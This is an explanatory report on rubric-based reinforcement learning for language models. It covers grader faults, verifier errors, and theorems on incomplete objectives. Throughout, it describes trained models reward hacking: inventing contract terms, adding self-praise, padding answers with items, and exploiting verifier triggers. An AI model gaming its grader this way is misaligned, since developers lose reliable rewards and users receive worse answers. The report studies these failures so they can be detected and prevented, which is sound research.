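# Incomplete grading rubrics, the reward hacking they allow, and how to test what a rubric covers

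## How a rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers to a task. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and researchers adopted them to compare language models. Since 2025, developers have also used them to train models, a method called rubric-based reinforcement learning. The score an answer receives becomes a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But a rubric can only score what its author listed, so if no criterion penalises some way of failing the task, training can raise the score while the answers get worse.

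Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the model produces. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can supply that number by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* credits it with many of the recent gains in language models' abilities. It works only where a clear automatic check exists, which rules out much ordinary work, such as summarizing a contract or replying to a worried patient.

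For tasks like these, developers had relied on human preferences. People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that such reward models tend to overfit to surface features such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons. A preference is also a single judgement that doesn't show which quality decided it. A rubric splits the judgement into statements that a person or a model can check one at a time.

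AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write those statements, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". One worker in the piece, a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people on a project for the data company Mercor. They spent hours on each task, writing a question that a chatbot user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

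### Where rubric rewards came from

The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rubric in that field turns an assessor's unspoken sense of quality into explicit criteria that other assessors can apply in the same way. School rubrics often grade each dimension on a scale. Most rubrics in this report have the form the paper calls atomic, in which each criterion is one pass-or-fail statement, such as "states the notice period".

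Safety training was an early use of written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the approach to Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a model judged answers against a fixed set of written principles. Rule Based Rewards followed in 2024 and used short natural-language rules directly as rewards. Written criteria appealed partly because safety policies change often. As Wolfe points out, a developer who relies on human preferences must adjust or recollect the data after each change, whereas written criteria only need editing.

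Those principles applied to every prompt. The next step was to write a separate rubric for each prompt, and the main early examples differ in who wrote the rubrics.

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 rubric criteria written by doctors. OpenAI made it to measure models, not to train them.

*Rubrics as Rewards* turned rubrics into a training method for medicine and science, with language models writing the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, gave GPT-4o about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini about 20,000 scientific ones, each with a reference answer, and had the models derive criteria from that answer, 7.5 per rubric on average. A small model trained on these rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's single rating from 1 to 10. HealthBench is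 itself graded with rubrics, but the model also gained 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, which suggests it learned more than how to satisfy rubrics. One generic rubric for all prompts did worse, and Gunjal and colleagues say this is because it misses the requirements and common failures specific to each prompt.

Models from several companies wrote the roughly 110,000 rubrics in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). First, models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each drafted criteria for a question, using a sample answer as reference. A model then merged the drafts, on the theory that different models overlook different things. Finally, a model compared two strong answers and added criteria for whatever set the best work apart. Questions on medicine and writing had more than 30 criteria on average. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained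 a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, first on answers filtered by the rubrics and then with the rubrics as reward. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's far larger GPT-5. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 38.8 to 58.5, which again suggests that the model learned more than how to satisfy rubrics.

Rubrics were adopted quickly because of results like these and the lack of a good alternative. By September 2026, *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a study of model-written rubrics, could describe rubrics as the standard way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable outcome.

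### One step of training

The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule for producing answers. Each training step begins with a prompt, and the policy writes several answers to it. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 per prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ.

A verifier then decides which criteria each answer meets. The verifier can be a person, but training requires so many verdicts that developers use another language model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the verifier receives the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric at once, and returns a short explanation and a true or false for every criterion. It is told to mark a criterion with several parts as met only if all the parts hold. Li and colleagues use ordinary code to check mechanical criteria such as word counts, and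 a model to check the rest.

The verdicts must now become one number. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. Criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should have or do, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

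The first sum adds the weights of the merits the answer has, and the second adds the weights of the faults it avoids, with the minus signs dropped. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a rubric with thirty criteria does not count for more than a rubric with five. If the only criterion is "the final answer is correct", the formula gives 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues observe that verifiable rewards are in this sense a special case of rubric rewards.

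The grader consists of the rubric, the verifier and the rule that combines the verdicts. This rule varies. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) subtracts the weight of each fault and divides by the positive weights alone, so a bad enough answer can score below zero. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which produced their best results. A fixed weighted sum is easier to inspect, but its weights are hard to tune.

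The last step is to update the policy using these rewards. Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the spread of rewards within the group. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, even a high one, those rewards have no effect on the update. Many training runs also keep the policy close to its starting point. Shan and Shao write the usual objective as the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, where $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

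During training, the policy receives only the prompt, not the rubric, so the criteria affect it only through the rewards, over thousands of updates.

### A contract summary

Suppose a firm wants brief summaries of its supplier contracts but writes a rubric with too few criteria. The rubric's three criteria are that the summary states the fee (weight 5), the end date (weight 3) and the notice period (weight 2). The policy produces two summaries of a contract with no penalty clause. One is short and accurate but leaves out the notice period. The other gives all three facts correctly but adds a made-up penalty for late payment.

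The short summary scores 0.8 and the one with the invented penalty scores 1.0, so they are 0.1 below and above their average of 0.9. The update makes summaries with invented details like that penalty more likely.

Now the firm adds a fourth criterion, "states a term not in the contract", with weight −5, which raises the total weight to 15. The short summary keeps its 8 points and earns 5 more for avoiding the fault, so it scores 13/15. The other summary stays at 10 points and scores 10/15. The short summary now scores higher, by the same margin as it scored lower before, so the update is equally strong in the opposite direction. The table adds a third summary that is both complete and accurate.

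| Summary | Fee (5) | End date (3) | Notice period (2) | Invented term (−5) | Three criteria | Four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | yes | yes | no | no | 8/10 | 13/15 |
| All three facts, invented penalty | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10/10 | 10/15 |
| All three facts, nothing invented | yes | yes | yes | no | 10/10 | 15/15 |

Under the first rubric, the third summary gets the same score as the second, so a policy that had learned to invent terms would get no extra reward for stopping.

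Dividing by the positive weights alone produces the same flip, with scores of 8/10 and 5/10. The flip would disappear if the grader gave a reward only when an answer met every criterion. Both summaries would then score zero under the longer rubric, since one lacks the notice period and the other has the invented term, and the pair would provide no training signal.

The result depends on the weight, because the deduction for the invented penalty has to exceed the 2 points for the notice period. With a weight of −1, the scores would be 9/11 and 10/11, and the summary with the invented penalty would still score higher, even though the rubric now lists that fault. Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric with a deduction this small, for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Using the right formula and recommending a safe dose each carry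 a weight of 5. Failing to mention the danger of correcting the acidity too fast carries −1, which amounts to one twenty-third of the reward under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues. For their own runs with a weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with a fixed scale on which such pitfalls weigh 0.9 and essential points 1.0.

A penalty can also be written as a positive weight for avoiding the fault. The firm could have given a weight of +5 to "states no term that is absent from the contract", and every score would have been the same. In the data of Mahmoud and colleagues, who took their rubrics from RubricHub, all the weights are positive, so the second sum in the formula is empty and any penalty has to be written this way.

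The target quality is what the firm wants from a summary, whether or not the rubric includes it. Here it includes not misleading the reader. Someone who reads the short summary may have to look up the notice period, while someone who trusts the other may pay a penalty that nobody agreed to. The firm would presumably prefer the first problem, but the three-criterion rubric gives the short summary the lower score. Reward hacking means raising the reward while target quality falls or fails to rise with it. *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of how to build better criteria, states that "once a rubric becomes a reward its defects become the policy's target". A policy that learns from the first rubric to pad its summaries with invented terms is reward hacking.

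The term "reward hacking" does not imply that the model planned anything, since the update favours whatever scored well, for whatever reason. A rise in the score is also not always hacking. If the policy learns to find the notice period and report it correctly, the reward and the target quality go up together. In this example, the verifier graded the second summary correctly. The summary states the fee, the end date and the notice period, so a more careful verifier would also have given it 10/10. If the verifier had credited the short summary with a notice period that it never mentions, the error would have been the verifier's, and a longer list of criteria would not have fixed it.

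## What counts as an omission and what is another fault of the grader

An omission is a missing criterion, and it can let a bad answer score well. Other faults can do the same: a criterion may be underspecified or wrong, a sound criterion may have too little weight, or the verifier may misapply a sound criterion. How to repair a bad reward depends on which fault caused it.

### Five faults

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an omission. A model wrote a rubric for a question about the capital of France, and the rubric checked only which city the answer named. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, because no criterion penalises the mistake. Yang and colleagues repaired the rubric by adding a check for the city's location.

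An underspecified criterion covers the right topic but is worded so loosely that a bad answer can meet it. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without stating what convergence means, so an answer that describes the concept wrongly gets full marks. Adding the correct definition to that criterion fixes the problem, so the rubric doesn't need a new criterion.

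A wrong criterion rewards an error or demands something the task doesn't call for, whereas an omission only fails to punish an error. Suppose the supplier contract has a notice period of 90 days, and the rubric's author misreads it as 30. The criterion "states that the notice period is 30 days" then gives points to a false summary and withholds them from a true one. *ImpossibleRubrics* has a medical example in a rubric about the drug ivermectin.

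A criterion can also be sound but carry too little weight to change which answer wins. The contract rubric had this fault when it deducted only one point for an invented term. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from their medical rubrics by what the judge has to check. Criteria that require checking whether statements are true, such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions", carried 3.6% of the total weight. An answer can fail a criterion like that and make up the lost points by mentioning more facts.

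Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measured how little of the score an answer can lose when it fails something important. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, had a language model play five specialists for each task, and called a criterion "core" if most of the five judged it essential. An answer that fails only the core criterion with the least weight keeps 95% of the score on average. Part of this is due to length, since an answer that fails one of twenty equally weighted criteria loses only 5%. There is clearer evidence of misplaced weight in 10 of the 48 rubrics where weights could be compared with the specialists' votes. In those 10, the criteria with more weight tended to be the ones the specialists thought less essential. The specialists were simulated, though, so in some of these cases the human author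 may have been right.

Combining several requirements in one criterion also changes what each is worth. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) took the "at least one of the following" criteria in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and split each into separate items that shared its points equally. When the same model regraded the same answers, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, because many answers had earned full credit for a single item. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change. A physician may well have meant that one item was enough. But if the physician wanted all of them, the original criterion gives no points for items after the first, so a policy has no incentive to include them.

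The remaining fault is verifier error. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that gave credit to an answer in English because the user had written in English, although the rubric had a different rule. Judges also add requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a sound answer about filters for public code because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary measure.

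### The perfect-verifier test

When a bad answer scores at least as high as a better one, we can find out whether the rubric or the verifier is at fault by imagining a perfect verifier, which gives the correct verdict on every criterion as written. If the bad answer would still score at least as high, the fault is in the rubric, and otherwise it is in the verifier.

| Fault | Example | Does the bad answer still win or tie? | Repair |
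|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | Paris placed in Asia | yes | add a criterion |
| Underspecified criterion | wrong account of convergence | yes | reword it |
| Wrong criterion | 30 days' notice instead of 90 | yes | correct or delete it |
| Too little weight | invented term costs one point | yes | raise the weight |
| Misapplied criterion | credit for a notice period the summary never mentions | no | improve the verifier |

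The words "as written" matter because a verifier that could guess what every author meant would hide underspecified criteria. Even so, it is not always clear whether the rubric or the verifier is at fault. If the criterion is "gives a definition of convergence", a wrong definition arguably meets it, and the rubric is at fault. If the criterion is "correctly defines convergence", a verifier that passes a wrong definition has made a mistake.

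It is harder to assign the fault when the criterion is "the answer is accurate", the answer gives a wrong drug dose, and the verifier passes it because it neither knows the right dose nor can look it up. This is a verifier error if the standard is a perfect verifier that knows every fact, since that verifier would have failed the answer. But if "perfect" only means reading the prompt, the answer and the rubric without mistakes, even a perfect verifier could not learn the right dose from them, and the rubric is at fault for not stating it. Aich and colleagues take this second view in RIFT, their list of rubric faults. They call such a criterion ungrounded, meaning that it asks for a factual check without giving the facts, a source or a procedure.

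The simplest choice is to assume that the perfect verifier knows every fact. Otherwise the same rubric would turn from sound to faulty whenever someone swapped the verifier. The drawback is that a rubric can then count as sound even if no available verifier can apply one of its criteria. On either view, missing a wrong dose is not an omission, since the rubric has a criterion against inaccuracy. But it has the same effect in training, because the policy loses no reward for giving the wrong dose. Counting the failures that a rubric mentions can therefore overstate how many the grader catches.

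The developer can fix this by giving the verifier a reference or a search tool, or the rubric's author can put the dose into the criterion. Yang and colleagues, whose method uses a model to attack and repair rubrics before training, require each criterion to state the facts needed to judge it. In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, five different verifiers picked the better answer more often with the repaired rubrics than with the originals. The relative gain was largest for the weakest verifier, GPT-4o-mini, on two of the three groups of tests. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such criteria reduce the knowledge a verifier must supply. The evidence is indirect, since the repaired rubrics differed in other ways too, and GPT-4o-mini gained the least on the third group.

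Ungrounded criteria seem to be common. Dixit and Hosseini asked five models to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, and a majority flagged 20.6% of the criteria as ungrounded. For 89.1% of the conversations, a majority also found that the rubric lacked a criterion the prompt implied.

These counts are rough, because the models often disagreed about which criteria had a given fault. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, pairs of models averaged between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault. Models are apparently much better at applying a rubric than at diagnosing one. The same models scored between 0.74 and 0.88 when they only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion. When Aich and colleagues planted faults in good rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name them, it correctly identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded criteria.

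### Which verifier errors training exploits

The judge can change the result of training even when the rubric stays the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed, varied the judge, and found a meaningful effect on the trained policy. The effect depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) separates over-acceptance, where the verifier marks an unmet criterion as met, from over-rejection, where it marks a met criterion as unmet. Over-acceptance can reinforce bad answers, while over-rejection withholds credit from good ones and may slow learning, though the paper does not measure either effect. These effects are reversed when a criterion describes a fault rather than a merit, such as "states a term not in the contract". A verifier that wrongly marks this criterion as unmet has overlooked the invented term and rewards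 a bad summary.

Grader mistakes also differ in whether the policy can learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies, mostly of tasks with right and wrong answers, and concluded that this matters more than how often the verifier errs. Suppose a verifier passes wrong answers at random with probability $a$ and fails right answers at random with probability $b$. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the gap shrinks from 1 to $1-a-b$. While the gap stays positive, training should still push towards right answers, but more weakly. In one study the review cites, a Qwen model scored 76% on a mathematics test when trained with correct rewards and 72% when the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in training. A Llama model, however, collapsed when they flipped 30%.

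Errors triggered by a specific feature of the answer are far more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". After training, only 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gained too little from doing so.

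### Injecting a known bias into a judge

In ordinary rubric training it is hard to watch a policy discover such a trigger, because nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric and another looks for a single irrelevant feature. The reward is

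$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, half the full range of the rubric score. A perfect verifier would never award this bonus, so CHERRL simulates a verifier error. Recording the two parts separately makes it possible to see when the policy starts earning reward through the bonus.

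Wang and colleagues rewarded four features: certain words, warm or reassuring phrases, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed layout. They tested each on instruction-following tasks and on medical conversations, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the policy. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, in which the biased reward kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. The hacking began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. The two exceptions were warm phrases in instruction following and the fixed layout in medical conversations, probably because the policy rarely produced those features in those settings.

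The policy found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Early in training, self-praise appeared more often in bad answers than in good ones, and hacking through self-praise began only at steps 460 and 478. Warm phrases in medical conversations were about equally common in both, and hacking began at step 68. How fast the hacking then spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, the model produced the fixed layout only 66% of the time, against at least 95% for the other features, and the layout spread most slowly. Six runs are too few to establish either pattern. Hacking also began earlier when the bonus was larger. In medical conversations with rewarded words, doubling $\alpha$ to 1.0 moved the start from step 91 to step 70.

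Training with the clean reward raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the reward included a bonus for self-praise, the model hacked it and its score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. Real judges' biases are probably smaller and less consistent than a fixed bonus of 0.5, so this drop is weak evidence of how much harm an ordinary judge would do.

### Measuring exploitation of ordinary verifiers

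Mahmoud and colleagues studied verifiers without an added bias. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. They compared the verifiers' judgments with those of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

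Every 25 training steps, they picked out the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, n_{i,k}\, r_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, n_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$, $n_{i,k}$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $r_{i,k}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. If a policy gains credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. The rate counts only new credits, so it leaves out mistakes the verifier had already made in the policy's favour at the previous check.

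With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's apparent gains between checks were false credit. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, showed the same rise of about 25 points, so using a larger policy did not avoid the problem.

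The rate is a share of new credits, so a rise can mean more false credit or less real improvement. Real improvement did stop in the medical run with the weak verifier. The reward calculated from the panel's verdicts peaked at step 250 and then fell slightly, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The model's score on HealthBench, which neither the verifier nor the panel graded, followed a pattern similar to the panel's, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and falling to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

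Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds because one panel member's approval is enough to clear a credit. This is convincing for the weak verifier but less certain for the strong one, which agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did in a separate test. Some of the strong verifier's remaining 15% to 28% may be cases where the panel was wrong.

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. A language model described why the verifier had gone wrong in each, and Mahmoud and colleagues grouped the descriptions into three types.

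In 36.0% of cases, the verifier gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of its parts. For example, a criterion might require a summary to state both the notice period and who may give notice, and the verifier might accept a summary that states only the notice period. It made these mistakes despite instructions to require every part. Splitting such criteria should prevent many of them, so editing the rubric can sometimes reduce verifier error.

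In 34.6% of the errors, the verifier treated something unstated as stated, for instance by inferring a reason that the answer never gave. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. For example, a summary that only discusses late payment in general might get credit for stating the exact late fee. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training.

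The exploitation rate cannot detect an omission, because the panel grades with the same rubric as the training verifier. All three panel members would give the Paris answer full marks under the original rubric, so the rate would be zero. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel's reward closely tracked the training reward as both rose, yet judges that compared the answers without the rubric usually preferred the untrained model's.

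## Why optimisation drives a model into the omission

An omission does not make answers worse by itself. If no criterion mentions the layout of a contract summary, and a poor layout does nothing to help the summary state the fee, training has no reason to spoil the layout. Training pushes answers into an omission when four things are true:

1. The rubric leaves out a quality that matters.
2. That quality competes with the listed ones for something limited, such as length, effort or the reader's attention.
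3. Training can reach answers that give up some of the omitted quality to get more of the listed ones.
4. Nothing else holds the omitted quality in place.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) distinguishes what medical rubrics reward from what they merely fail to penalise. Before any training, researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed. Recommending a risky test that the patient did not need changed the reward by 0.3 points, less than the roughly one-point change from a harmless paraphrase, so the needless test was in effect neither rewarded nor penalised. Naming one more concrete item, without any analysis of it, added 7.3 points. A policy trained on this reward has no incentive to recommend needless tests for their own sake, but it has a strong incentive to name more items and faces no penalty if some of them are needless tests.

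### Ten units of effort

Suppose that writing a contract summary takes ten units of effort. The model spends $a$ units on finding and stating the facts that the rubric lists, and $b$ units on making sure that it invents nothing, which the rubric omits. Each extra unit helps less than the one before, which a square root can express:

$$a+b=10, \qquad \text{target quality}=\sqrt a+\sqrt b, \qquad \text{rubric reward}=\sqrt a$$

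The untrained model starts at $a=1$ and $b=9$. It is careful but leaves out most of the facts.

| Effort on listed facts ($a$) | Effort on avoiding inventions ($b$) | Rubric reward | Target quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The reward rises all the way down the table, so someone who watches only the reward can't tell that quality peaks at $a=5$. Quality rises up to that point because the model was neglecting the listed facts and the rubric corrects that. After it, every unit that moves to the listed facts lowers quality. The last one adds 0.16 to the reward and takes 0.84 from the quality.

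If reward hacking means that the reward rises while quality falls, it begins at $a=5$. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy is reward hacking only if its true reward ends up below that of the policy it started from. Here that happens after $a=9$. A researcher who compares only the first and last versions of a model is in effect using the stricter definition, and would call a run that stops at $a=8$ a success even though the model was better halfway through.

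### What has been proved

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, but the objective given to the optimiser includes only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. Resources are limited, so the optimiser cannot keep raising every attribute forever. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

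Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an unmentioned attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one and score higher, so the optimisation would not have converged. In the effort example, that minimum is $b=0$.

That outcome need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation is certain to push the person's utility below any given level. The first is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness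 the guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. Suppose utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute. The condition then holds if raising any attribute by one unit always uses at least some fixed amount of the resource, and if the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The square roots in the effort example have this shape, but effort cannot fall below zero, so quality cannot drop below 3.16. If quality were $a+b$, the condition would fail, and moving effort between the two would do no harm.

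Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that ranks posts for a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total utility eventually falls below where it began. The theorem is about optimisation that runs to completion, though, and developers can stop a training run earlier.

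Economists have long known about this problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone with several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. Their example was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression.

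Write $B_1$ for the benefit of one more unit of effort on tested skills and $B_2$ for the benefit of one more unit on untested skills. Let $C$ be the teacher's own cost of effort, with subscripts for its second derivatives. If the teacher does not mind risk, the best bonus per unit of tested effort is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

The fraction is how much untested effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of tested effort. The bonus should equal the benefit of the tested effort minus the benefit of the untested effort it displaces. When the two kinds of effort compete, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best bonus falls, possibly to zero, but when one makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger than $B_1$.

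Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A building contractor divides effort between work the customer can measure, such as finishing on time, and work the customer can't, such as attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the customer should pay a fixed wage, because any bonus for the measured work would draw all the effort to it. This assumes that the contractor does a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The equivalent in rubric training is to give every answer the same reward, which produces no update under GRPO. Applied literally, then, the advice is not to train on a rubric that omits something essential, and to keep whatever attention to detail the model's answers already show.

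Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that a trained model behaves as if it were dividing a fixed budget of effort, guided partly by the reward and partly by the developer's real aims. If $\lambda$ is the share of guidance that comes from the reward, the trained model in the effort example would maximise $\sqrt a+(1-\lambda)\sqrt b$. They prove that for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, qualities that the grader leaves out never get more effort than they should, and generally get less.

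The theorem shows that training with an incomplete grader achieves less than the possible improvement, not that it leaves the model worse than before. With $\lambda=0.5$, the model settles at $a=8$ and $b=2$, where quality is 4.24. This is below the best possible 4.47 but above the starting value of 4.00.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) needs far fewer assumptions. It defines two reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the reward and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, omitting the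 kitchen is harmless, because a plan that cleans one more counted room can lose at most the kitchen in exchange, which leaves the owner no worse off. In this setting, omissions are safe as long as everything left out matters no more in total than any single item the reward counts.

This protection disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.5 on average. That is more than the zero it would earn by always cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner gets an average of half a clean room instead of a whole one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that already score well does not avoid the problem.

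A language model is a random policy, and training changes its probabilities in small steps, so the result suggests that practically every rubric is hackable. That doesn't mean training will hack every rubric. Skalse and colleagues stress this, and they cite an earlier study that built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. The theorem also covers any imperfect reward, so it can't be used to tell a dangerous omission from a weight that is slightly off. It also assumes a set of policies that can vary in every direction, which may not be possible for a real network. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume more about the world, which lets them predict an actual loss.

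### When good qualities rise together

Rewarding one quality can also improve another that the rubric omits, because good qualities often go together. A model that reads a contract more carefully will find the notice period and also invent fewer terms, so a rubric that rewards only finding the notice period may improve both. This is the case of negative $C_{12}$ in the teachers' formula. Wang and Huang accept this but note that an omitted quality still gets too little effort unless it correlates perfectly with the listed ones.

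Rubric reward can also correlate with quality before training and stop doing so during it. Suppose the untrained model's answers differ in total effort. The more thorough answers then do better on both the listed facts and the omitted checks, so reward rises with quality. Training first brings every answer up to the full ten units of effort. After that, the model can gain reward only by moving effort from the checks to the listed facts. *Correlated Proxies* allows for this in its definition of reward hacking, which requires the reward to correlate with true quality under the starting policy.

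Improving one quality of an answer can worsen another even if effort is unlimited. Each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, then ten claims are all right 60% of the time and thirty claims only 21%. A rubric that gives credit for facts and has no criterion against false claims will favour the answer with thirty claims. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this pattern even under their strong verifier, with answers becoming more complete but less correct, concise and relevant.

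Long answers also use up the reader's attention. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training made medical answers four times as long. One answer recommended calling the emergency services, but only after 2,165 characters of other material. It would get full credit on a criterion that requires only that the advice be present, although someone in an emergency may never read that far.

How hard each criterion is to meet also matters. If $p_k$ is the chance that an answer meets criterion $k$, the expected reward is a weighted sum of these chances. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water, even though it requires clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a reward-maximising policy will therefore collect the easy points first. This argument about the incentive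 doesn't prove what a training algorithm will do, but the editing experiment supports it. Deleting the most important advice from an answer lowered the score by only 0.9 points, so an answer that dropped the advice and named one more item scored higher than the original.

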